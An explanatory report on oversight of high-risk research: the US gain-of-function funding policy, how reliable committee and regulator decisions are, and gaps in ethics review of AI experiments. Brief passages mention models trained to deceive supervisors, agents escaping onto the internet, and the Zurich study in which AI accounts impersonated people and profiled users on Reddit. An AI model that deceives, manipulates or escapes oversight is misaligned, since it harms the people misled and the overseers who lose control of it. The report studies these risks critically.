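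Work that "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes, with similar consequences, belongs to a separate category that may still receive money.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible after a national third-party body has reviewed the project and made a recommendation |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
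| Other research abroad that could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |

A proposal that might fall into the second row goes through these steps:

1. Before applying, the researcher states in writing whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition. The institution attests that this is correct, and an official it has designated certifies the application.
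2. The researcher and the institution's own review entity carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis and submit it with the proposal.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes to the experiment that would keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. The third-party body reviews the project and sends the agency a recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable".
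5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the researcher and the review entity must accept the plan as one of the terms.

An agency can ask for a faster review if the likely benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The agency must consult two White House officials before asking. The faster review should take no more than 30 days.

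The institutional review entity must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest in a project under review. The policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community but does not require it, so every reviewer could be a colleague of the researcher proposing the work. A US ethics committee, by contrast, must have at least one member with no tie to the institution.

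The review entity also works with the applicant to write the risk-benefit assessment that the third-party body receives. This is efficient because the applicant knows the experiment best. But if a member of the review entity disagrees with the assessment, the policy doesn't require the entity to pass on the objection, so national reviewers may have to ask for the case against a project.

Once the work is under way, the review entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. Under the policy, if the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must also halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The rule suits biology, where an experiment can unintentionally produce a more transmissible virus, but it depends on the researcher recognising the result and being willing to report it.

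Institutions must train researchers every year on dangerous gain-of-function research and keep a record of everyone who accepts and complies with the policy. No specific rule covers a proposal whose lead researcher has missed the training. An agency could treat the missed training as a breach of the policy, or it could require the researcher to complete it before the work starts, as ethics committees do when a training certificate is missing.

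### Audits, penalties and exclusions

A researcher whose first written answer is "no" avoids the risk-benefit analysis and the national review, unless someone else notices that the project is dangerous. The funding agency must look for dangerous projects that researchers and institutions have failed to identify. The third-party body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of "no" answers each year.

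That figure is a maximum, and the body could audit far fewer. Even at the maximum, a false answer would have a three-in-four chance of not being selected for that year's random audit. The arrangement still improves on the 2017 framework in one respect, because a body outside the funding agency can examine some projects that nobody referred to it.

The penalties make a false answer risky even when an audit is unlikely. An agency may withdraw a researcher's or institution's current funding and bar them from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Institutions that falsely certify compliance may also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money by deception, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

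The ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded research of this kind to their main funding agency each year, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews. Extending the ban to everyone would need legislation.

Most purely computational research is exempt as well. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent and the work would meet one of the definitions.

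The line between designing a virus and making one is easy to apply, and a design alone cannot infect anyone. But the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm to society, and a workable design for a more transmissible virus could qualify. A team could complete and share such a design without the third-party body seeing it.

The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but monitoring does not give it the power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* also reported that technology executives and scientists had asked lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening would add a check when someone tries to turn a design into a physical agent.

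### How the new body will decide

The agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the third-party body. It will include government officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and ethics, and it must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body will write its own charter, procedures and criteria. No charter had been made public as of early October.

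The policy does not set a voting rule for the members. US ethics committees approve studies by a majority of the members present, but the new body could choose a different standard. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper would have passed under a simple majority rule and just met a two-thirds rule, but it would have failed under a three-quarters or consensus rule.

The choice of voting rule matters more here than in 2012, because the body's main task is to make sure a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Suppose 12 members think an experiment has only a slight chance of producing a more transmissible virus, while six think the risk is substantial. If the six are right, the government may not fund the experiment at all. Under a simple majority rule, a few votes could decide a serious disagreement about a possible pandemic, but requiring consensus would let one unusually cautious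 member block useful work.

How the body will treat dissent is also unsettled. It must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information, but it does not have to disclose the votes, the minority's reasons or whether the agencies followed its advice.

The policy also does not settle whether an agency may depart from that advice. The body makes a "final recommendation" to "inform the funding agency's decisions", which most naturally means that the agency must wait for the recommendation but makes its own decision. The agency could certainly decline to fund a project that the body had cleared. To fund one that the body considered prohibited, it would have to maintain that the body had classified the work wrongly, and the policy does not require it to explain why.

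The charter could fix part of this by requiring the body to record each vote and publish the minority's reasons as far as security allows. The agencies could promise in their guidance to give written reasons whenever they reject a recommendation. Under such rules, the NSABB would have published a member's reasons for dissenting in 2012, which instead became known through a leaked letter.

Some critics want to take the decision away from funders. The molecular biologist Alina Chan has called for a binding standard that neither the scientists nor their funders would write or enforce, according to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. The new body does not meet this demand, because the funding agencies set it up and receive its advice. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board with the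 power to approve or refuse funding, according to GAO.

### Is the line in the right place?

Supporters argue that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all, so the government should rule them out in advance. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The bird flu dispute supports acting early, since the NSABB had to choose between publishing dangerous details and withholding useful ones only because the experiments had already been done.

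In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, believes the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also welcomes the decision to define research by its possible results. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of named pathogens, and no list can include everything scientists might make.

Defining research by its results has the drawback that someone has to predict them. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complains that the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is ambiguous and that the penalties for misjudging it are high.

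Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. That partly answers the complaint that the definitions could cover almost anything. But the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research ineligible for funding. If experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 5%, that is probably not trivial, but they could reasonably disagree about whether it is substantial, and therefore about whether the project goes to review or is ineligible for federal funding.

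The policy is also unclear about weighing benefits. It forbids dangerous gain-of-function research "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition contains an instruction to weigh a study's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. An applicant cannot tell whether a large enough benefit would take a study out of the prohibited category.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). In the same article, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall says she believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. Because Lipsitch supports the policy's aim, his criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

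The penalties could discourage researchers even if officials apply the definitions sensibly. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results may lose funding, and the policy does not expressly exempt honest mistakes. Agencies could choose lenient penalties, but a young scientist choosing a subject may not want to rely on that. Some will study safer viruses instead, which may be right for a few projects but a loss for others.

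HHS replies that the government will keep supporting research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. That does not fully answer the critics, because scientists often study how a virus spreads or resists treatment long before the findings can lead to a product. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better laboratories would make accidents less likely but would not stop someone else from misusing a published method.

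NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the agencies have issued their guidance and the third-party body exists. The guidance is due by 17 November 2026. A project that the NIH suspended in June 2025 would have waited 17 months by then, and a 90-day review starting that day would last until mid-February 2027.

The wait could be even longer, because institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up the review entities that help prepare the assessments. If the third-party body takes longer than 90 days, the policy does not approve the research automatically or give the researcher a way to force a decision. Automatic approval would be reckless for research that could start a pandemic, but the body could publish how long each review takes, which would show whether 90 days is a realistic target.

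## How reliable these decisions are

A committee can follow every rule and still approve a dangerous study or block a safe one. How often this happens depends on how well experts recognise real problems, and nobody appears to have measured that directly for high-risk research. The nearest evidence is on agreement between reviewers, between committees, and between regulators and their advisers.

### How often reviewers agree

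Most studies of agreement between reviewers use grant applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

One of their measures was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from other things, such as a reviewer's strictness or the order in which they read the applications. If the ICC is 1, everyone who reviews the same application gives it the same score. If it is 0, one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

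The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders and was highest at the Norwegian Cancer Society. If one of its reviewers scored an application one point above average, the best guess for a second reviewer's score would be only about 0.3 points above average.

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of the differences between them. The funders typically used three to five reviewers, which raised the intraclass correlation (a measure of reliability) of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. The Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and another funder, the Foundation Dam, would need 14.

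The Norwegian figures are not unusually low. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.26 for 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund.

The ICC can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. At the Kavli Trust, reviewers' scores were on average one point away from the application's mean, compared with about half a point at Dam. Kavli still had the higher ICC because its scores covered a wider range. When all the applications are about equally good, even small disagreements between reviewers can hide the differences in quality.

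This may explain some of the lowest agreement found in earlier research. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven studies with ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50, several of which covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Agreement was higher when researchers analysed the full range. Some reviewers agree much more than the Norwegian ones did. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to an EU research programme.

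In Norway, specialists disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although they might be expected to agree more. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently out of line with their colleagues, so a committee has little reason to assume that a specialist who objects alone is a difficult person.

Grant scores measure overall merit, so these results do not give an error rate for safety objections, which are specific claims that a committee can check. Two reviewers might score a trial 3 and 5 and still agree that its dosing interval is too short. But the results are a good reason not to rely on one reviewer's silence, because a different reviewer might well have objected.

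### The same study before different committees

Ethics committees can also disagree about the same study. GenOSept, an EU-funded observational study of the genetics of sepsis in critically ill patients, needed approval from committees across Europe. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that in three countries, committees reached different decisions at different centres, and that one country did not let any of its citizens take part.

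Differences between countries' laws may have justified some of this variation, but they are a weaker explanation for variation within a single country. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the centres that wanted to join could do so.

Approval times also varied, and nine countries took more than a month. If those countries had been as fast as the others, the project would have gained a combined 74 months of recruitment in its first two years.

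Committees may disagree partly because their members differ on what they should judge. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a small US study of how members of animal research committees viewed scientific merit and alternatives to animals. The members were unclear about what they should assess. One such committee could give great weight to an objection to a study's design that another would largely disregard.

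According to *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, checklists and standard procedures help committees handle common issues consistently, but new kinds of research raise more abstract ethical problems. High-risk proposals often involve new methods, so committees may be least consistent when reviewing them, even though mistakes in these reviews would do the most harm.

### When the FDA departs from its advisers

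The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, and then makes its own decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) compared the votes with the decisions from 2010 to 2021.

| Advisers' vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Not approved within a year |
|---|---|---|
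| In favour (149 drugs) | 127 | 22 |
| Against (66 drugs) | 8 | 58 |

After a year, the FDA's position differed from the vote for 30 of the 215 drugs, or 14%. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a similar result, with the agency's later actions matching the recommendations from 75 of 88 meetings (85%) on drug approvals or safety. The two studies cover some of the same years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

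A vote against a drug often delayed its approval rather than preventing it. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. In most cases the agency did not reconvene its advisers before approving a drug they had voted against, according to a summary of the Daval study in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. In those cases, the agency did not find out whether the advisers would still have objected.

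These studies cover drugs that companies have already tested on patients by the time the advisers vote. An ethics committee reviewing a first human trial may have only laboratory and animal results, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to how often a committee would reject advice about a research proposal.

The studies also don't measure how often a regulator overrules a minority of its advisers. If ten advisers favour a drug, two oppose it and the FDA approves it, they count this as agreement. But the studies show the value of recording votes, since researchers could compare the advice with the decision only because both were public. That comparison may be impossible for the new US body for pathogen research, which can keep its votes secret.

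### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Reviewers had raised serious objections to the trial four years earlier, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1995) record how the committee dealt with them. At the time, gene therapy trials needed this committee's approval.

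The trial was for people with a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. The researchers planned to use a modified cold virus to carry a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver. They would give increasing doses to 18 adults, mainly to test safety.

Robert Erickson, one of the committee's main reviewers, thought the virus might be toxic. In baboons, it had raised blood levels of liver enzymes 12-fold, a sign of liver damage. Similar damage in a patient could cause a dangerous build-up of ammonia. He also objected that the participants would be nearly free of symptoms, and that threading a catheter into the liver's artery was too invasive. Another reviewer, Rochelle Hirschhorn, wanted more animal research with improved viruses first.

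The researchers, Mark Batshaw and James Wilson, replied that adults could give their own consent and that drugs could control a rise in ammonia. They would start with a dose far below the level that had harmed animals. They also agreed to inject the virus into a vein and to screen people who carried the faulty gene but had no symptoms.

Erickson said that this had removed most of his concerns, and he proposed approval. Stephen Straus, another member, was still worried about liver injury and found it hard to justify the trial in relatively healthy people. The committee approved it by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions, on these conditions:

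- The team would give the virus through a vein.
- It would state clearly which people without symptoms it would exclude.
- Participants would stay in isolation until tests showed that they were no longer shedding the virus.
- Nobody with hepatitis B or C could take part.
- The consent form would cover the risks of the new route, lifetime follow-up, contraception and autopsy.

The main reviewers had to approve the team's response to each condition, so Erickson and Hirschhorn could check whether their own objections had been met. Current US guidance on conditional approval does not recommend this.

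When the FDA approved the trial in 1997, it reversed the condition about the vein and asked the team to use the liver's artery after all, according to Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*. It reasoned that the virus would reach the liver anyway, and that delivering it there directly might keep it from spreading. The researchers did not tell the NIH committee of the change. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999) record that Batshaw apologised for this after Gelsinger's death.

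One participant had already taken the highest dose without a life-threatening reaction when Gelsinger received it on 13 September 1999. About 18 hours later, Gelsinger developed jaundice and his mental state changed. Several of his organs then failed, and he died on 17 September.

Investigators later accused the team of breaking the trial's rules. In a letter to Wilson, the FDA (2002) made these allegations, among others:

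- The protocol required the trial to stop if anyone had a severe (Grade III) toxic reaction, but it continued after two participants had Grade III rises in liver enzymes.
- The team treated a man whose ammonia level was 91 micromoles per litre the day before, although the limit was 70.
- The team told the university's ethics committee that there had been no significant toxicity from the treatment.
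- The consent form did not mention that higher doses of the virus had caused a dangerous clotting disorder in monkeys.

Wilson contested many of the FDA's allegations. In 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled with the government without accepting its claims, according to Steinbrook.

The objectors were right that the virus could seriously harm people who had little to gain from the trial. But they expected it to injure the liver and make ammonia build up. Gelsinger died after an immune reaction throughout his body that led to lung failure, which the animal studies had not predicted. If the committee had accepted Straus's objection, it would have prevented his death, though partly for the wrong reason.

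Going back to injecting the virus into the artery may not have made the trial more dangerous. Erickson told the committee that the risk to the liver would be about the same by either route. A later NIH report, quoted by Steinbrook, concluded that the high dose had probably overwhelmed the liver and spilled into the rest of the body. An injection into a vein would have sent the virus through the bloodstream from the start. The committee's condition did little about the objection to the virus, although it dealt with the one to the catheter.

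The alleged breach of the stop rule is more closely connected to the death. If the team had stopped the trial after the first Grade III reaction, Gelsinger would not have received his dose when he did. But the trial might still have resumed, since after one of these reactions the FDA had only required the team to add another participant at the same dose level.

*Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that the Penn researchers admitted to some lapses but did not believe these had caused the death. Seachrist's BioWorld article quotes Philip Noguchi of the FDA calling the death "a separate issue from reporting events to us". The inaccurate reports still mattered, because the ethics committee might have questioned the higher doses if it had known about the earlier reactions. But even if the team had followed every rule, the immune reaction might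 have remained unknown until somebody received a large enough dose.

### Three reviewers and a fatal flaw

Even if reviewers make mistakes, a committee can choose how many must object before it blocks a study. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers work independently. Each notices a fatal flaw 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proposal 10% of the time.

| Rule | Flawed proposals stopped | Sound proposals stopped |
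|---|---|---|
| Any one objection blocks | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Two reviewers must object | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 21.6% | 0.1% |

If any one reviewer can block a proposal, a flawed one gets through only when all three miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If two must object, the reviewers block a flawed proposal when exactly two notice the flaw (43.2%) or all three do (21.6%), a total of 64.8%. The same method gives the figures for sound proposals.

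The best rule depends on how common flawed proposals are and how much harm they would do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals have a fatal flaw. Letting any one reviewer block a proposal, instead of requiring two, would stop about 29 more flawed proposals and 219 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if approving a flawed study does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as blocking a sound one, which is probably true for an experiment that could start an epidemic but probably not for a study whose worst result is a wasted grant.

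A committee can also limit the harm from a false alarm by responding to a single objection with a deferral and a further expert opinion instead of a refusal. Most sound proposals that drew an objection would then be delayed but could still go ahead.

This assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In practice, they may have similar training, read the same papers and rely on the same animal data. Suppose 30% of fatal flaws are ones that none of the three would recognise. Each reviewer would then have to catch about 86% of the rest to still catch 60% overall.

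| Rule | Flawed proposals stopped, independent reviewers | Flawed proposals stopped, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection blocks | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| Two reviewers must object | 64.8% | 66.1% |

Each reviewer is as good as before, but the share of flawed proposals that get through under the stricter rule rises from 6.4% to 30.2%. The stricter rule then stops hardly any more of them than the two-objection rule. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help much, because they could never stop more than 70% of flawed proposals. Ten independent reviewers would stop almost all of them.

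Reviewers can all miss the same problem. In the TGN1412 trial, neither the regulator's assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute gaps between doses. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that very high agreement may mean that reviewers are too alike to notice what the others miss. A committee that wants a second opinion on a risky method should therefore ask someone from a different field, and get that person's view before showing them the other reviews.

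### What outcomes cannot show

Reviewers' decisions can't be fully tested against how studies turn out, because outcomes exist only for studies that somebody approved. When reviewers refuse a study, nobody can tell whether the refusal prevented a disaster or blocked a useful experiment.

Disasters are also rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a committee decides well. If 1% of the studies a committee approves end in disaster, it has about a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 studies. A more careless committee, with a rate of 2%, would still see none more than a third of the time.

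A safe result is only weak evidence that an objector was wrong. Suppose an objector puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, the applicant puts it at 0.1%, and the committee thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the study ends safely, the probability that the objector was right falls only from 50% to 47%. If it ends in serious harm, that probability rises to 99%.

The same caution applies to the Crick reviewers' doubts about the supply of embryos. It would also apply to the dissenters' fears about Fouchier's H5N1 paper if nobody ever misused it.

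Committees could learn more by testing their reviewers directly. Researchers could write realistic proposals, plant fatal flaws in some of them, and send both the flawed and the sound ones to several committees. This would replace the invented 60% and 10% with real figures and show whether different reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. The test could not measure how often reviewers miss dangers that nobody yet knows about, because its writers would not know to include them.

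## What review AI experiments receive at universities and under law

A high-risk AI experiment trains or tests an AI system in a way that could seriously harm people or systems outside the experiment if it went wrong. Most such experiments never go before an ethics committee. For example, a university team could normally train a model to find and exploit security flaws without needing an ethics committee's approval.

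### Why ethics committees miss most AI experiments

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, federal regulations have since 1981 defined a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains private information that identifies them. The current wording also covers biological samples.

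A team that studies how an algorithm behaves collects data about the algorithm. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that committees such as the one at their own university, Stanford, therefore do not treat this work as human-subjects research, and that most AI research goes ahead without review by these committees. The answers below are an interpretation of the definition of human-subjects research.

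| Experiment | Would a US ethics committee normally review it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers send AI-written messages to forum users and record the replies | Yes, because they interact with living people and collect data about them |
| Researchers train a model on public posts | Usually not, because the posts are not private |
| Researchers train a model to deceive its supervisors, then test it on other models | No, because the data are about the model |
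| Researchers let an AI agent attack a copy of a company's network | No, for the same reason, even if the agent might reach the real network |

How dangerous the experiment is makes no difference to these answers. Even research on what people write may escape review. A 2021 study of research using Reddit data found that only 13.9% of the papers mentioned a term like "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

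Even when a committee reviews an AI experiment, under the approval criteria that HHS reproduces it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. If researchers pay volunteers to talk to a highly persuasive chatbot, for example, the committee can ask whether the conversations might distress the volunteers, but it should not count the chance that a political campaign will later use the published method on millions of voters. This rule keeps committees from blocking research because they dislike where its findings might lead, but it also excludes from review what may be the study's largest risk.

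The exclusion does not cover accidents during the experiment. If the chatbot sent abusive messages to strangers, the harm would come from the study itself and not from later use of its results. But the strangers are not subjects, and the approval criteria mainly address risks to subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that ethics committees also identify and minimise risks to such bystanders, and argues that this falls reasonably within their remit. The recommendation helps only when a committee is already reviewing a study, so an AI agent tested without human participants would still go unreviewed.

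Widening the committees' remit might not solve the problem. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) say that the United States is the only country that bars ethics committees from considering downstream consequences, but they oppose giving American committees this job in their current state. They say the system is overburdened, committee members are poorly trained, and the committees are ill-equipped to foresee such consequences.

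They also point out that informed consent cannot protect people from harm to a whole group, because someone who refuses to take part remains exposed if others agree. The same problem arises in testing an AI agent that might escape onto the internet. A committee reviewing such a test would need expertise in computer security, and its usual work on consent forms would help little. The US policy on dangerous pathogens does not require suitable review either, since it exempts most purely computational research.

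### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A committee may be unable to stop an AI experiment even when it plainly involves people. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such an experiment on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team's AI system wrote 1,783 comments, The Decoder reported, and the users did not know they were debating a machine.

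Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor the comments to users, a second AI system read their posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this system that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

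The project had gone to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, it contained four studies, and only this one used AI bots. A magazine report reproduced by the AI Incident Database suggests that the committee learned of the study only about a year later, but the university told The Washington Post (2025) that the review took place in 2024. If so, the researchers received the advice in time to follow it.

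In the university's account to 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave three pieces of advice:

- The researchers should justify their approach better.
- They should inform the participants as much as possible.
- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

The university added that such assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

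Following the third piece of advice would have ended the study in its existing form, because the forum banned AI-generated comments. A committee with the power to refuse would have had to choose between requiring compliance before the study began, which would have forced a redesign, and deciding that the study was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The Zurich committee could recommend compliance without making that choice, and the researchers then made it themselves. The second piece of advice, to inform people "as much as possible", was also loose, because a team that believes any disclosure would ruin its experiment can claim to have followed it without telling people anything.

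According to the moderators' account in the AI Incident Database, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it first. The committee therefore never considered the profiling of users, arguably the most intrusive part of the study. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get approval before making such a change, unless participants need immediate protection.

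The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025, after arguing with the researchers for more than a month. They had also complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal, the findings important, and suppressing publication disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply. It also quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

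Reddit then said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised an investigation. It also said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

The researchers' best argument was that people would have behaved differently if they had known that a machine was writing to them. But the researchers could have asked the moderators beforehand, since the moderators had helped with other studies. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who had not consented. That method cannot show how someone in the middle of a real debate would react. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that the Zurich study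 did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, which makes the deception harder to justify.

A US ethics committee could have refused the study, but might not have. The Common Rule allows a committee to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. Members who judged the risk as the University of Zurich did might have approved at least the original design. The main advantages of binding review would have been a clear decision on the platform's rules and a second review when the method changed.

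### Stanford's review of harms to society

Funders can give a review force without new legislation, because researchers need their money. In 2020 Stanford University began an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) for proposals to its institute for human-centred AI, known as HAI. Researchers do not receive their grants until they have completed it. Bernstein and colleagues, who set it up, describe these steps:

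1. Applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then explain which design decisions will reduce those risks.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments.
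4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that cause most concern, and decides which applicants must respond.
5. Those applicants revise their plans in discussion with the panel's chairs.
6. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

In early versions, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added a second half to the first step, asking for specific countermeasures.

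The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, but that result alone, like the HFEA's few refusals, does not show whether the review was lenient.

In one case from that year, a team planned an AI tutor, and the panel asked what would stop schools from using it to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. This commitment constrains the design, and a reviewer could check whether the system meets it.

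The other team wanted to measure stress at work and recognised that employers or repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. The panel asked which features of the design would prevent this. The researchers mainly described how they would protect the study's own data. They eventually promised to explain the importance of the privacy features in all their papers, and the panel recommended the grant. An employer who later bought the technology could ignore those papers, so most of the original objection remained unresolved.

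The leaders of 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and all were willing to go through the review again. Of these, 58% said that it had influenced their design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. These are the researchers' own judgements, and nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. Some had applied to the programme partly because it included the review.

In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, however, only four people could identify a specific part of the research that they had changed. Two of those changes were significant, and one team considered rebuilding its project around privacy. Another person said the comments, which came at the funding stage, might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

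The panel raised new risks for 26 of the 35 seed projects but offered specific countermeasures for only six. One medical researcher complained that it had not helped with the hardest question, whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

By November 2024, the ESR had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, a team was developing software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and the panel pressed the team to do more to keep others from using it to design poisons. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel. The panel then began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

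When no feasible precaution is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Stanford's figures do not show how often this has happened or whether the institute has funded such a project anyway. The review is still in use, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

European funders can enforce researchers' commitments more strictly. Under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants completed an ethics checklist, and at least two outside experts screened many of the proposals in line for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At the European Research Council, the precautions researchers propose for ethically complex projects become part of the grant contract, Waeiss and colleagues report. Stanford's panel reviews each project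 again as part of the researcher's annual report.

Many other funders ask mainly about benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that the usual references to "public benefit" and "societal needs" give applicants little incentive to mention possible harm.

The Stanford process could be adapted to high-risk AI experiments, but its reviewers would need different expertise. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns into 14 themes, and none dealt specifically with damage an AI system might do to outsiders during the experiment. The process also cannot compel teams that do not need the funding, including researchers at AI companies that follow their own safety frameworks. Each proposal takes up several academics' time, and Waeiss and colleagues worry that a review of thousands of proposals would become a perfunctory checklist.

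### Testing in real-world conditions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to some AI experiments regardless of who funds them. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

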